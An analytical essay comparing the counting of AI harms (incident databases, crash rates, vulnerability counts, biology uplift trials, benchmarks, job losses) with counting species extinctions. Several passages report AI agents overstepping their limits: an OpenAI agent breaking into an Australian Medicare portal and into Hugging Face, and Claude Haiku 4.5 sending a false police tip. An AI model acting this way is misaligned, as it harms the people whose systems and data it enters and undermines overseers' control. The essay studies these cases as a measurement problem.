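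Lists are more useful when they come from people who find cases in different ways. Researchers can also compare three or more lists and model how strongly they depend on each other, but they still have to make an assumption about the cases that appear on no list. A beetle species that lived in one valley and died out before any collector arrived had no chance of being listed, so the overlap between lists contains no information about it.

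## What records of AI incidents capture and miss

Lists of AI incidents are the closest equivalent to the Red List's documented extinctions, because each entry is supposed to record something that happened. But the standard of proof is much lower: assessors list a species as extinct only when they have no reasonable doubt, whereas the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive that relies on outside contributors, accepts alleged harm and even near misses. One AI failure can also produce several entries, while a species appears on the Red List once, so an AI incident count can include some harm more than once even if it misses most of the total.

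### How a case gets into a database

The AI Incident Database depends on people sending in reports, most of them news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that just 123 named contributors have supplied 84 per cent of the submissions. A human editor decides whether each report describes a new event. A second article or a later lawsuit about the same event goes into the existing record. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the editor considers whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A near miss counts if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot. It usually doesn't count if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

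The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor instead. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that software groups news articles into events, about 1,000 of which involve AI each day. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, sort these into incidents, which caused harm, hazards, which plausibly could, and unrelated news. Another model compares each new case with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and decides whether to merge them. (The page gives the yield as around 10 incidents or hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.)

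The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) AI Incident Tracker uses LLMs to rate the AIID's reports for severity, cause and type of risk (MIT AI Risk Repository, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). It collects no cases of its own, so its agreement with the AIID is not evidence that either is complete.

| Record | Source of cases | What counts | Latest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Submitted reports, checked by editors | Alleged harm or near miss | Incident numbers up to 1618 (end of July 2026) |
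| OECD monitor | Automated search of world news | Harm, or a plausible risk of it | About 17,048 (mid-September 2026) |
| MIT tracker | The AIID's reports | Same as the AIID | None of its own |

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has more than ten times as many entries as the AIID, partly because it includes hazards, which made up 5,312 of its 14,530 entries when Mengesha and colleagues checked in 2026. Recent hazards include a bank chief executive's warning about job cuts and an argument over whether AI could make the price of Bitcoin crash, and nobody had yet been harmed in either case.

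### How the count can change while the harm stays the same

The bookkeeping equation for extinctions needs one more factor here, for duplicates:

entries = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share recorded × entries per recorded harm

Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harms of some kind each year. In the second year, journalists take more interest, and their follow-up articles create more duplicate records.

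| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share recorded | 5% | 8% |
| Entries per recorded harm | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Entries | 60 | 120 |

The count doubles although nothing has become more dangerous.

Real duplicates can have a larger effect than that. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm by US users or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing general articles about the problem and merging duplicates left one case for 2024 and three for 2025. Duplicates arise partly because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles will probably become separate events, and a lawsuit over a death may come months afterwards.

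The software also makes the opposite mistake of combining events that have little in common into one entry. An entry from September 2026 covers both a security breach by AI systems from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

Human editors avoid most of these errors, but they still have to decide where one event ends and the next begins. The AIID has one incident for fake airport videos of Kosovan voters supporting the politician Albin Kurti and another for fake videos of voters opposing him. It also has a single incident for Discord, a chat platform whose automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. Counting the people harmed instead of the incidents creates a different problem, because one or two entries can dominate the total. When Mengesha and colleagues counted people harmed in incidents involving chatbots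 and self-harm, the AIID total rose at least 5,000-fold, from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, so the total rose partly because the company had published a statistic.

The number of recorded incidents also depends on what editors look for. The AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, compared with 109 in the previous three months. Daniel Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press. Fifteen of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The *AI Incident Roundup* for the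 previous quarter describes a similar search of Balkan news, so the earlier count of 109 also reflects what someone chose to look for. Similarly, museum collecting in the Seychelles may have produced a burst of apparent insect extinctions.

Changing rules make it even harder to compare incidents over long periods. The AIID's current guide, from October 2026, lets editors keep one record for a whole disinformation campaign and another for a notable event within it. The OECD switched to LLM classification in November 2024 and is still relabelling older cases. MIT plans to reclassify its whole collection with a newer model and revised instructions, which could create an apparent trend in severity or remove one. In MIT's pilot study, two expert reviewers rated the severity of ten incidents, and their agreement score was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.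 Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that totals for past years also keep changing as editors add old cases.

The OECD tries to correct for press attention by dividing incidents and hazards by all AI news, and reports that this share has fallen. But the share would fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' stock prices, so the decline would be reassuring only if the amount of AI news tracked the amount of AI use.

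### What never reaches a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and its place in a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it, and disclose it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident. As an illustration, if 70 per cent of harms passed each step, only about 12 per cent would enter the database. The total loss can therefore be large even when most harms pass each step.

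The harms most likely to be recorded are sudden, public and obviously connected to AI, such as a fatal robotaxi crash. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring system that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No applicant has the resources to pursue a case, no journalist reports the problem, and the lender eventually replaces the system. The harm would go unrecorded, as the loss of a species does in a dark extinction.

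Studies of AI incident databases agree that under-reporting is serious, but they provide more evidence about which incidents are missing than about how many. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, say that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the AI Incident Database (AIID), and that nearly all of those come from English-language reports. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that 47 per cent of the cases in another database, AIAAIC, were from the United States. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings, also found a tilt towards large English-speaking firms.

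The bias may also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, argues that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while failures that have become routine attract fewer. Some early deepfake scams made international news, for example, but newspapers have little reason to cover new cases once such scams are common. The second effect is probably much stronger, according to the paper. If so, the number of recorded incidents could stay flat while harm increases.

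The overlap between two databases could in principle be used to estimate how many incidents both miss. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, with 1,143 from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. They counted these after removing duplicates, so the figures don't show the overlap. Even with the overlap, the estimate would probably be too low, because the databases draw on many of the same news stories.

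### How long recording takes

The AIID gives a date for 144 of the 148 incidents it added between May and July 2026, which allows a rough measure of delay.

| When the incident happened | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2026 | 56 | 39% |
| January–April 2026 | 35 | 24% |
| 2025 | 41 | 28% |
| 2024 or earlier | 12 | 8% |

More than a third of the incidents happened before 2026. One, a stroke allegedly caused by a surgical navigation system, dates from May 2023. The table makes recording look faster than it is, because it leaves out incidents from those months that nobody had found yet. Epidemiologists could correct for a stable delay, but a deliberate search for old cases changes the delay.

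In one of the missing incidents, on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. The dates below come mainly from *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's account and on reports in the Guardian and TechCrunch.

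| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 18 June | 0 |
| OpenAI discovers the breach | mid-August | about 58 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 84 |
| Agency staff read the email | 11 September | 85 |
| The agency alerts Australia's signals directorate | 15 September | 89 |
| The breach is in the news | 24 September | 98 |

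Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating first and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. But more than two-thirds of the 84-day delay had passed before the company knew about the breach. It found the breach while reviewing past activity, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July. Without that second incident, the first might have stayed hidden for much longer.

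In the Philadelphia case, people had evidence of an AI incident from the start but didn't recognize it. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, had sent a false tip in July to a police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and it took two months for anyone to detect and report that an AI system had sent it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic was much better placed than the police to discover this because it could examine what its model had been doing.

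For incidents like these, the public record depends heavily on what companies look for and choose to publish. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. The agents may have behaved unusually badly in those months, or OpenAI may have searched those months more thoroughly. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. Ranking companies by the number of cases they disclose would make a company that investigates carefully and publishes everything look worse than one that does neither.

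### Crashes per mile

Incident data are much better for driverless cars because someone also tracks the miles driven. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes above a certain severity if the automated system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Mengesha and colleagues combined these reports with estimates of distance driven.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
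|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 |
| Miles driven | about 57 million | about 187 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 |

The number of crashes nearly doubled while the crash rate fell by about 40 per cent. The mileage is less certain than the crash count. To estimate the 2025 mileage, the team scaled up the miles driven by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry. Using only one of those estimates would give a rate of about 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles, depending on which was chosen. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the rate fell whichever estimate is used.

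A falling rate still doesn't show whether the cars are safer than the drivers they replace, which requires a comparison with human drivers. Waymo estimates that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in November 2026.

Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a national average for human drivers would be a poor baseline for Waymo's fleet, which drives mostly in cities. People also leave many minor crashes unreported, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo did the analysis itself and had to decide how to handle both problems, but other researchers can dispute those decisions and recalculate the result, which nobody can do with OpenAI's 19 cases.

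Even 270 million miles is too little driving to say much about deaths. Road crashes in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so average human driving would lead to about three deaths over that distance, and the actual number could easily be one or five by chance.

An injury rate also leaves out failures that don't injure anyone. The AIID's summer batch includes reports of Waymo cars obstructing an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, driving onto a flooded road and entering closed construction zones on freeways. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered another construction closure, although the company said there had been no collisions or injuries. Injury rates from past miles are a limited guide to safety after the next software update, which could introduce the same fault into many cars at once.

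### What reporting laws would add

Few laws require companies to report AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the position as of May 2026:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers only | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office |
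| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A similar handful | Much the same as California |

They found no other jurisdiction with a duty to report AI incidents specifically, so Australia had no such rule when the agent got into its Medicare portal.

These laws should make disclosure more reliable for the most serious cases, since companies will have to report them. They will add much less to the public record, because the EU doesn't require authorities to combine or publish the reports, and the state laws don't require public disclosure of individual reports. Mengesha and colleagues also argue that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. The false tip in Philadelphia would almost certainly fall below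 the reporting thresholds in all of these laws.

A company also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, whatever the deadline. California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. A similar rule in Australia might have shortened the three or four weeks between OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare breach and its email, but not the eight weeks before the discovery.

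None of these reporting duties supplies a denominator for calculating incident rates. The AI Act separately requires providers to monitor their systems after release, but it doesn't specify how to analyse the data. AI companies are well placed to count chatbot conversations and the tasks their agents attempt. If they had to publish those counts alongside their incident reports, researchers could start calculating incident rates for chatbots and agents, as they already do for cars.

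## Capability tests and vulnerability counts as proxies for AI harm

Incident reports describe harm that has already happened. Companies and researchers test new AI models to judge what they might do, using tasks that range from answering biology questions to breaking into practice computers. A test score is a proxy, like a Red List threat category, and several other things have to happen before a high score leads to any harm.

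If a model could help someone attack a company's computers, the attacker still needs access to the model and has to decide to use it. The attack then has to work on real computers, which may differ from those in the test, and get past the company's defences. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of would-be attackers multiplied by the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. An AI agent can also cause harm that nobody intended, in which case the number of attempts depends on how agents behave rather than on how many people want to attack.

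Suppose 1,000 people a year would like to carry out a certain kind of attack.

| | Weak model | Strong model | Strong model, weaker defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model can do the task in a test | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Person gets access to the model | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Person with access tries | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Attack works outside the test | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Defences fail | 1% | 1% | 50% |
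| Expected successes a year | 0.01 | 0.09 | 4.5 |

The strong model makes attacks nine times as likely to succeed, but the expected number of successful attacks is still less than one in ten years. Anyone checking the record after five years would probably find none and might conclude that the test was irrelevant. If the defences then weaken, the expected number rises to 4.5 a year, compared with 0.5 a year for the weak model. The strong model had already increased the harm that a failure of the defences would cause, even if no attack had yet succeeded.

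In practice, the other chances rarely stay fixed when models improve. More people may try an attack once it becomes easy, and a stronger model may be better at getting past defences. But companies can restrict access to their strongest models, and defenders can use them to find weaknesses before attackers do. A rise in capability could therefore increase harm more than ninefold, or reduce it.

### More vulnerabilities and more attacks

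Software security is the best-measured case, because researchers count both software flaws, called vulnerabilities, and how many of them attackers have exploited. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by 13 November. Another count, by CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in the whole of 2025. VulnCheck also found that the share exploited had stayed at about 1.4 per cent.

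At a steady share of 1.4 per cent, the number of flaws that attackers use would have doubled, from about 670 of 48,150 to about 1,400 of 100,222, with seven weeks of the year still to go. The share for 2026 may also rise, since attackers have had little time to use flaws published in November.

Most of the increase in the vulnerability count comes from better searching. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck credits AI-assisted searches with "a majority of what we're seeing", although Anthropic's own bug-finding programme, Glasswing, accounts for only 442 of the year's vulnerabilities. Most of these flaws were presumably in the software already, just as beetles were in the forest before taxonomists named them. But publishing a flaw changes the danger, because it lets owners fix their software and shows attackers where to look. If owners act faster than attackers, a rising count could be followed by fewer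 attacks.

The number of published vulnerabilities also depends on how many organisations can issue the official identifiers. More can now do so, which increases the number published without affecting how many flaws attackers exploit. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, lists 57,883 new vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 and 674 that catalogues newly listed as exploited. The site deliberately does not divide one number by the other. The exploited share could fall just because more flaws receive identifiers.

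Counting exploited flaws directly avoids that problem but creates others. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's researchers counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly average. Their total is barely a fifth of Zero Day Clock's. This is probably largely because they counted only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited during the period, whereas a catalogue can list an old flaw that attackers have only just started using.

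The Google researchers attribute the growth mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that are already public. They think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a fix, which shows where the flaw was. In July, a VulnCheck researcher quoted in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) said AI was doing more to find flaws than to exploit them, so it still seemed to help defenders more. The share of AI-discovered flaws that had been exploited, 1 per cent, was slightly below the 1.4 per cent for all flaws. That might mean AI finds less dangerous flaws, or just that the flaws it finds are newer.

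Published attack code is a weaker proxy. By mid-August 2026, VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups, already 87 per cent of its total for 2025. But *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) explains that its staff most often reject entries on the code-sharing site GitHub because they contain no attack code. Many rejected entries are AI-written descriptions or placeholders.

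Even a verified exploit is weak evidence of how much harm will follow, since attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against a million websites. Severity scores don't solve this, because they describe only what an attacker could do with a flaw. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) recommends that security teams also consider whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, which of their systems it exposes, and what an attack would cost the business.

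### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, security experts expected attacks on a huge scale through PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. Together, the flaws could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), researchers had found worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because the researchers could not exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with some help from AI, developed attacks that worked, removing one obstacle that had protected millions of servers.

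Calif notified the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The largest web hosts received fixes before everyone else. The table shows how public knowledge changed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | First known attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 21 October | The PHP Foundation releases the fixes publicly |
| 22 October | German, Dutch and Japanese officials know of no successful attack |
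| 23–24 October | Most of the attacks in a campaign against firewalls |
| 26 October | The US cybersecurity agency confirms exploitation |
| 29 October | News reports describe the firewall campaign |
| 23 November | News reports describe a related flaw |

Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws by 22 October. Banks in Japan went offline, although Japanese officials knew of no successful attack. The loss of banking services is a harm caused by the flaws, but a count of break-ins would not include it.

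Evidence of successful attacks followed, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no mass attacks. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), based on data from the security firm's own network, recorded attempts from 1,187 internet addresses in five days. The number of new addresses had levelled off at about 130 a day. Alspach's *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) also found that the feared mass attacks had not appeared, though the extent of successful attacks was unclear.

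The first detailed reports of successful attacks came at the end of October. According to Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026), the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six, and another firm, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign that compromised 24 firewalls. Most of the firewall attacks took place on 23 and 24 October, before CrowdSec and Alspach published their reassuring accounts on 26 and 27 October. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) also reported a break-in at a European government body, where attackers reached password data and showed signs of using AI agents.

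Dream's account gives numbers for several steps between a flaw and a break-in. The attackers found about 19,000 firewalls connected to the internet and narrowed them to 5,000, then to 240 that were in countries that interested them and ran software their attack could handle. They compromised 24, which was a tenth of their targets but only 0.13 per cent of the firewalls they had found. On 22 of the 24, they only left a hidden way back in. As with an extinction debt, most of the harm from those 22 break-ins may come later, or may never come if the owners find the intrusions in time.

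The attackers used Chinese AI models and had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This does not show how much AI contributed, because a skilled group might have carried out the same campaign without AI.

### Did patching prevent the mass attacks?

Whittaker thinks giving the largest hosts early fixes probably prevented many break-ins, but also that "we got lucky". Amazon saw some exploitation before the public release, which suggests that a few skilled attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found them independently. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to four days before the fixes came out.

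Patching can't be the whole explanation, because many servers still ran outdated versions of PHP and there were no reports of mass attacks on those either. The flaws were also hard to exploit. CrowdSec knew of no public attack code that worked reliably on an ordinary PHP server, and experts told Greig that attackers would have to tailor most attacks to their targets. Few groups have the skill to do that, and those groups may prefer to attack a government network rather than many small blogs.

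The fixes may also have protected servers that didn't get them. Writing a reliable attack takes work, and attackers have less reason to do it if the largest hosts are already safe. If so, comparing patched with unpatched servers would understate how effective patching was. Conservation has a similar problem when a programme that removes rats from an island also helps birds it wasn't meant to protect.

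The difficulty of the attack and the speed of patching probably worked together, since the difficulty gave owners more time to patch. Publishing reliable attack code would provide a better test. If patching had been the main protection, break-ins should then rise sharply on the remaining unpatched servers and stay low elsewhere. But a patched server may not stay safe. Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described another flaw in November that reopened the attack path.

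In early December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been an emergency or an overreaction. It could have been an emergency even if the damage was small. In late October, nobody knew how soon someone would write reliable attack code, and precautions were sensible if there was a real chance that it would be soon.

### Biology tests and laboratory work

Biology provides better evidence on whether success in a test carries over to the real world, because researchers have run controlled trials. These trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do with access to AI than with other resources, usually an internet search.

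Leading models do very well on capability tests. They matched or beat human experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine biology and programming. According to the paper, earlier question-and-answer tests showed that models had expert knowledge, but not that they could complete work with many steps.

The two most relevant studies of novices, both published in 2026, had very different results.

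| | Computer-based tasks | Laboratory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Comparison | AI access or internet only | AI access or internet only |
| Work | Eight sets of written and programming tasks | Five practical tasks over eight weeks |
| Overall result | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | No significant gain on the main measure |

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave written questions to 10 people without a scientific background and programming tasks to 47 people with one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory study, randomly assigned participants to work with or without AI and registered its plan before they started. The group with AI made modest gains in partial progress but was not significantly more likely to succeed on the main measure.

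The two results are on different scales. Novices with AI could be 4.16 times as accurate as those without it only if the unaided group got less than a quarter of its answers right. The laboratory result does not rule out a real benefit. If 5 of 76 people succeeded without AI and 10 of 77 with it, the success rate would nearly double, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. Previous laboratory trials were much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with 8 participants and another with 10.

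The gap between the two kinds of task is still plausible. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses both studies, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a similar finding from a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, in which professional scientists said they use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

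One explanation is that practical work depends on skills people learn only by doing it. That is probably true, but Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give another reason in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Their team at SecureBio and the research institute RAND read the conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so the trial is weak evidence about current models. Better advice might still not be enough for a novice to succeed, and someone would have to repeat the trial with current models to find out.

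Robots might remove part of the practical obstacle. In one demonstration for *ABC-Bench*, a model wrote instructions for a routine procedure and a laboratory robot carried them out successfully. If this became common, results from people working by hand would be a poor guide to what an AI system could accomplish, just as extinctions caused by rats on islands are a poor guide to extinctions caused by logging on continents.

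Both trials also leave out much of what an attack would require. Their participants were not trying to hurt anyone, and those in the laboratory trial did not have to find a laboratory. A large uplift would therefore not mean many attacks, and experts with harmful intentions could still benefit even if the measured uplift were small.

### When two models tie on a benchmark

Work tasks don't carry the dangers of biology, so researchers can more freely compare models' test scores with their performance on real tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also grades models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects.

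| Model | Capabilities index | Epoch's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | About the same as GPT-6.2 Astra | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About the same as Claude Fable 5.2 | 65% |

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) gives the two older models' scores on Epoch's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports a 17-point gap between the two newer models, even though they roughly tied on the index. None of the six models in that round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

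Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark results can differ from performance at real work. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and they set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones rather than to match what a human worker can do. Companies also sometimes train their models to do well on the benchmarks. Epoch's own tasks require a model to gather background information and use various tools, as its staff do.

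Combining many tests into one number also hides some differences between subjects. Lee splits the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, while Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. A forecaster worried about cyberattacks should probably weigh the software score more heavily than the total.

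Testing models on more realistic tasks does not settle which one is better. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks, even though the model did badly at software engineering. GDPx covers fields such as chip design, law and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate by design. Epoch's tasks represent the work of one research group. A bank or a hospital could get a third ranking by testing the models on its own work.

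The same score can also mean very different things depending on the consequences of failure. If its errors are independent, an agent that completes a task correctly 95 per cent of the time has only an 8 per cent chance of doing it 50 times in a row without a mistake, so an employer would still need someone to check its work. An attacker whose agent succeeds just 5 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries, provided no one stops the attempts.

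## Diffuse AI harms: employment and mental health

If a firm hires nine trainees instead of ten because of AI, nobody can say which applicant lost the job. The firm never chose which one to leave out, and the person who would have been hired tenth probably blames the economy or a bad interview. Because individual cases can't be identified, researchers can estimate this kind of harm only by comparing what happened with a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Researchers whose baselines for this firm range from nine to eleven trainees would estimate between zero and two lost jobs.

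### From lists of tasks to jobs at risk

Forecasts of job losses often start from exposure scores. Hernæs and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, explain a widely used one, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. Eloundou's team took the list of tasks that make up each occupation, and human experts and the model GPT-4 judged whether access to an LLM would at least halve the time each task takes. The score is

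β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

E1 is the share of tasks that an LLM could speed up this much by itself, and E2 is the additional share it could speed up if someone built suitable software around it. An occupation's score is E1 plus half of E2. If an occupation has 20 tasks, with 8 in the first group and 6 in the second, its score is 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55. In the Norwegian version, software developers score 0.77, office clerks 0.60, nurses 0.34 and office cleaners 0.03.

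A score of 0.60 doesn't mean 60 per cent of clerks will lose their jobs. Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of an office's work. The work overall then takes 25 per cent less time, so the office could do the same amount with a quarter fewer people, or a third more with the same people. The outcome depends on how much more work customers want at the new price. Tasks also depend on each other. A nurse who spends less time on paperwork may do the rest of the job better, while someone whose job consists of one or two tasks could be replaced even if the average score is low.

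Hernæs and Kostøl stress that the score describes what LLMs could theoretically do in early 2023, not the risk of losing a job. Treating it as the share of jobs that will disappear is like assuming, as Meadows did, that species die out in direct proportion to the forest cleared.

Forecasters therefore add assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and how demand will change. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million US workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to move to new jobs. These workers would not necessarily end up unemployed, and the report says the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces.

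Goldman Sachs projects that AI could displace one in 11 workers, or more than 14 million people in the United States. It expects most of the layoffs to come during a recession, because companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). These delayed layoffs would resemble an extinction debt, and the forecast has the same weakness, since a lack of layoffs today can't count against it. The next recession would provide a test. If the forecast is right, exposed occupations should lose a larger share of their jobs, relative to other occupations, than they did in recessions before 2022.

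### Layoffs, missing jobs and unemployment

The main US figures measure different things, and only some of them use a baseline.

| Measure | Figure | What it counts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs attributed to AI | 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026 | Announced cuts for which the company named AI as the reason | None |
| Goldman's model | About 11,000 jobs a month, as of June 2026 | Net loss in industries affected by AI | Modelled employment without AI |
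| Missing white-collar jobs | 1.5 million | Shortfall in employment | Growth from 2005 to 2019 |
| Data-centre construction | 319,000 jobs since 2022 | Extra construction jobs | Wider construction trend |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% in November 2026 | People without work who are looking for it | None |

The first, second and fourth figures come from *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The 208,000 layoffs average about 5,000 a month, less than half of Goldman's modelled loss. The count excludes hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled when people leave. It may also include cuts that would have happened anyway, since a company can blame AI for layoffs it made because of poor sales.

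The reasons employers give for job cuts also change much faster than AI's real effect on jobs plausibly could. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October, a fall of 97 per cent, while business use of AI was still growing. Attribution is harder still if, as Andy Challenger of the same firm argues, companies are spending the money for these jobs on AI whether or not AI is doing the work. For example, a company that lays off 50 people to pay for computer chips has cut jobs because of AI, even though AI has not replaced those workers.

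The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US estimate that the United States is missing 1.5 million white-collar jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the country has about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with 33.4 million if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so more than half of the missing jobs are growth that never happened. The researchers say that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

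Jobs that were never created resemble dark extinctions, in which species die out before anyone discovers them, because researchers can estimate how many there were but can't name any of them. The estimate for jobs is less secure than the one for Singapore's undiscovered butterflies, though, because those butterflies did live on the island and the missing jobs exist only in a projection.

Low unemployment doesn't rule out a loss of this size. If all 1.5 million missing workers were looking for work, the unemployment rate would be about 0.9 percentage points higher. But many people who can't get an office job take another kind of job. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up* (Gioino, 2026) reports that graduates from AI-exposed fields have been taking lower-paid work in shops and restaurants. These graduates count as employed, just as a tree that can no longer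 reproduce still counts in a survey of a cattle pasture.

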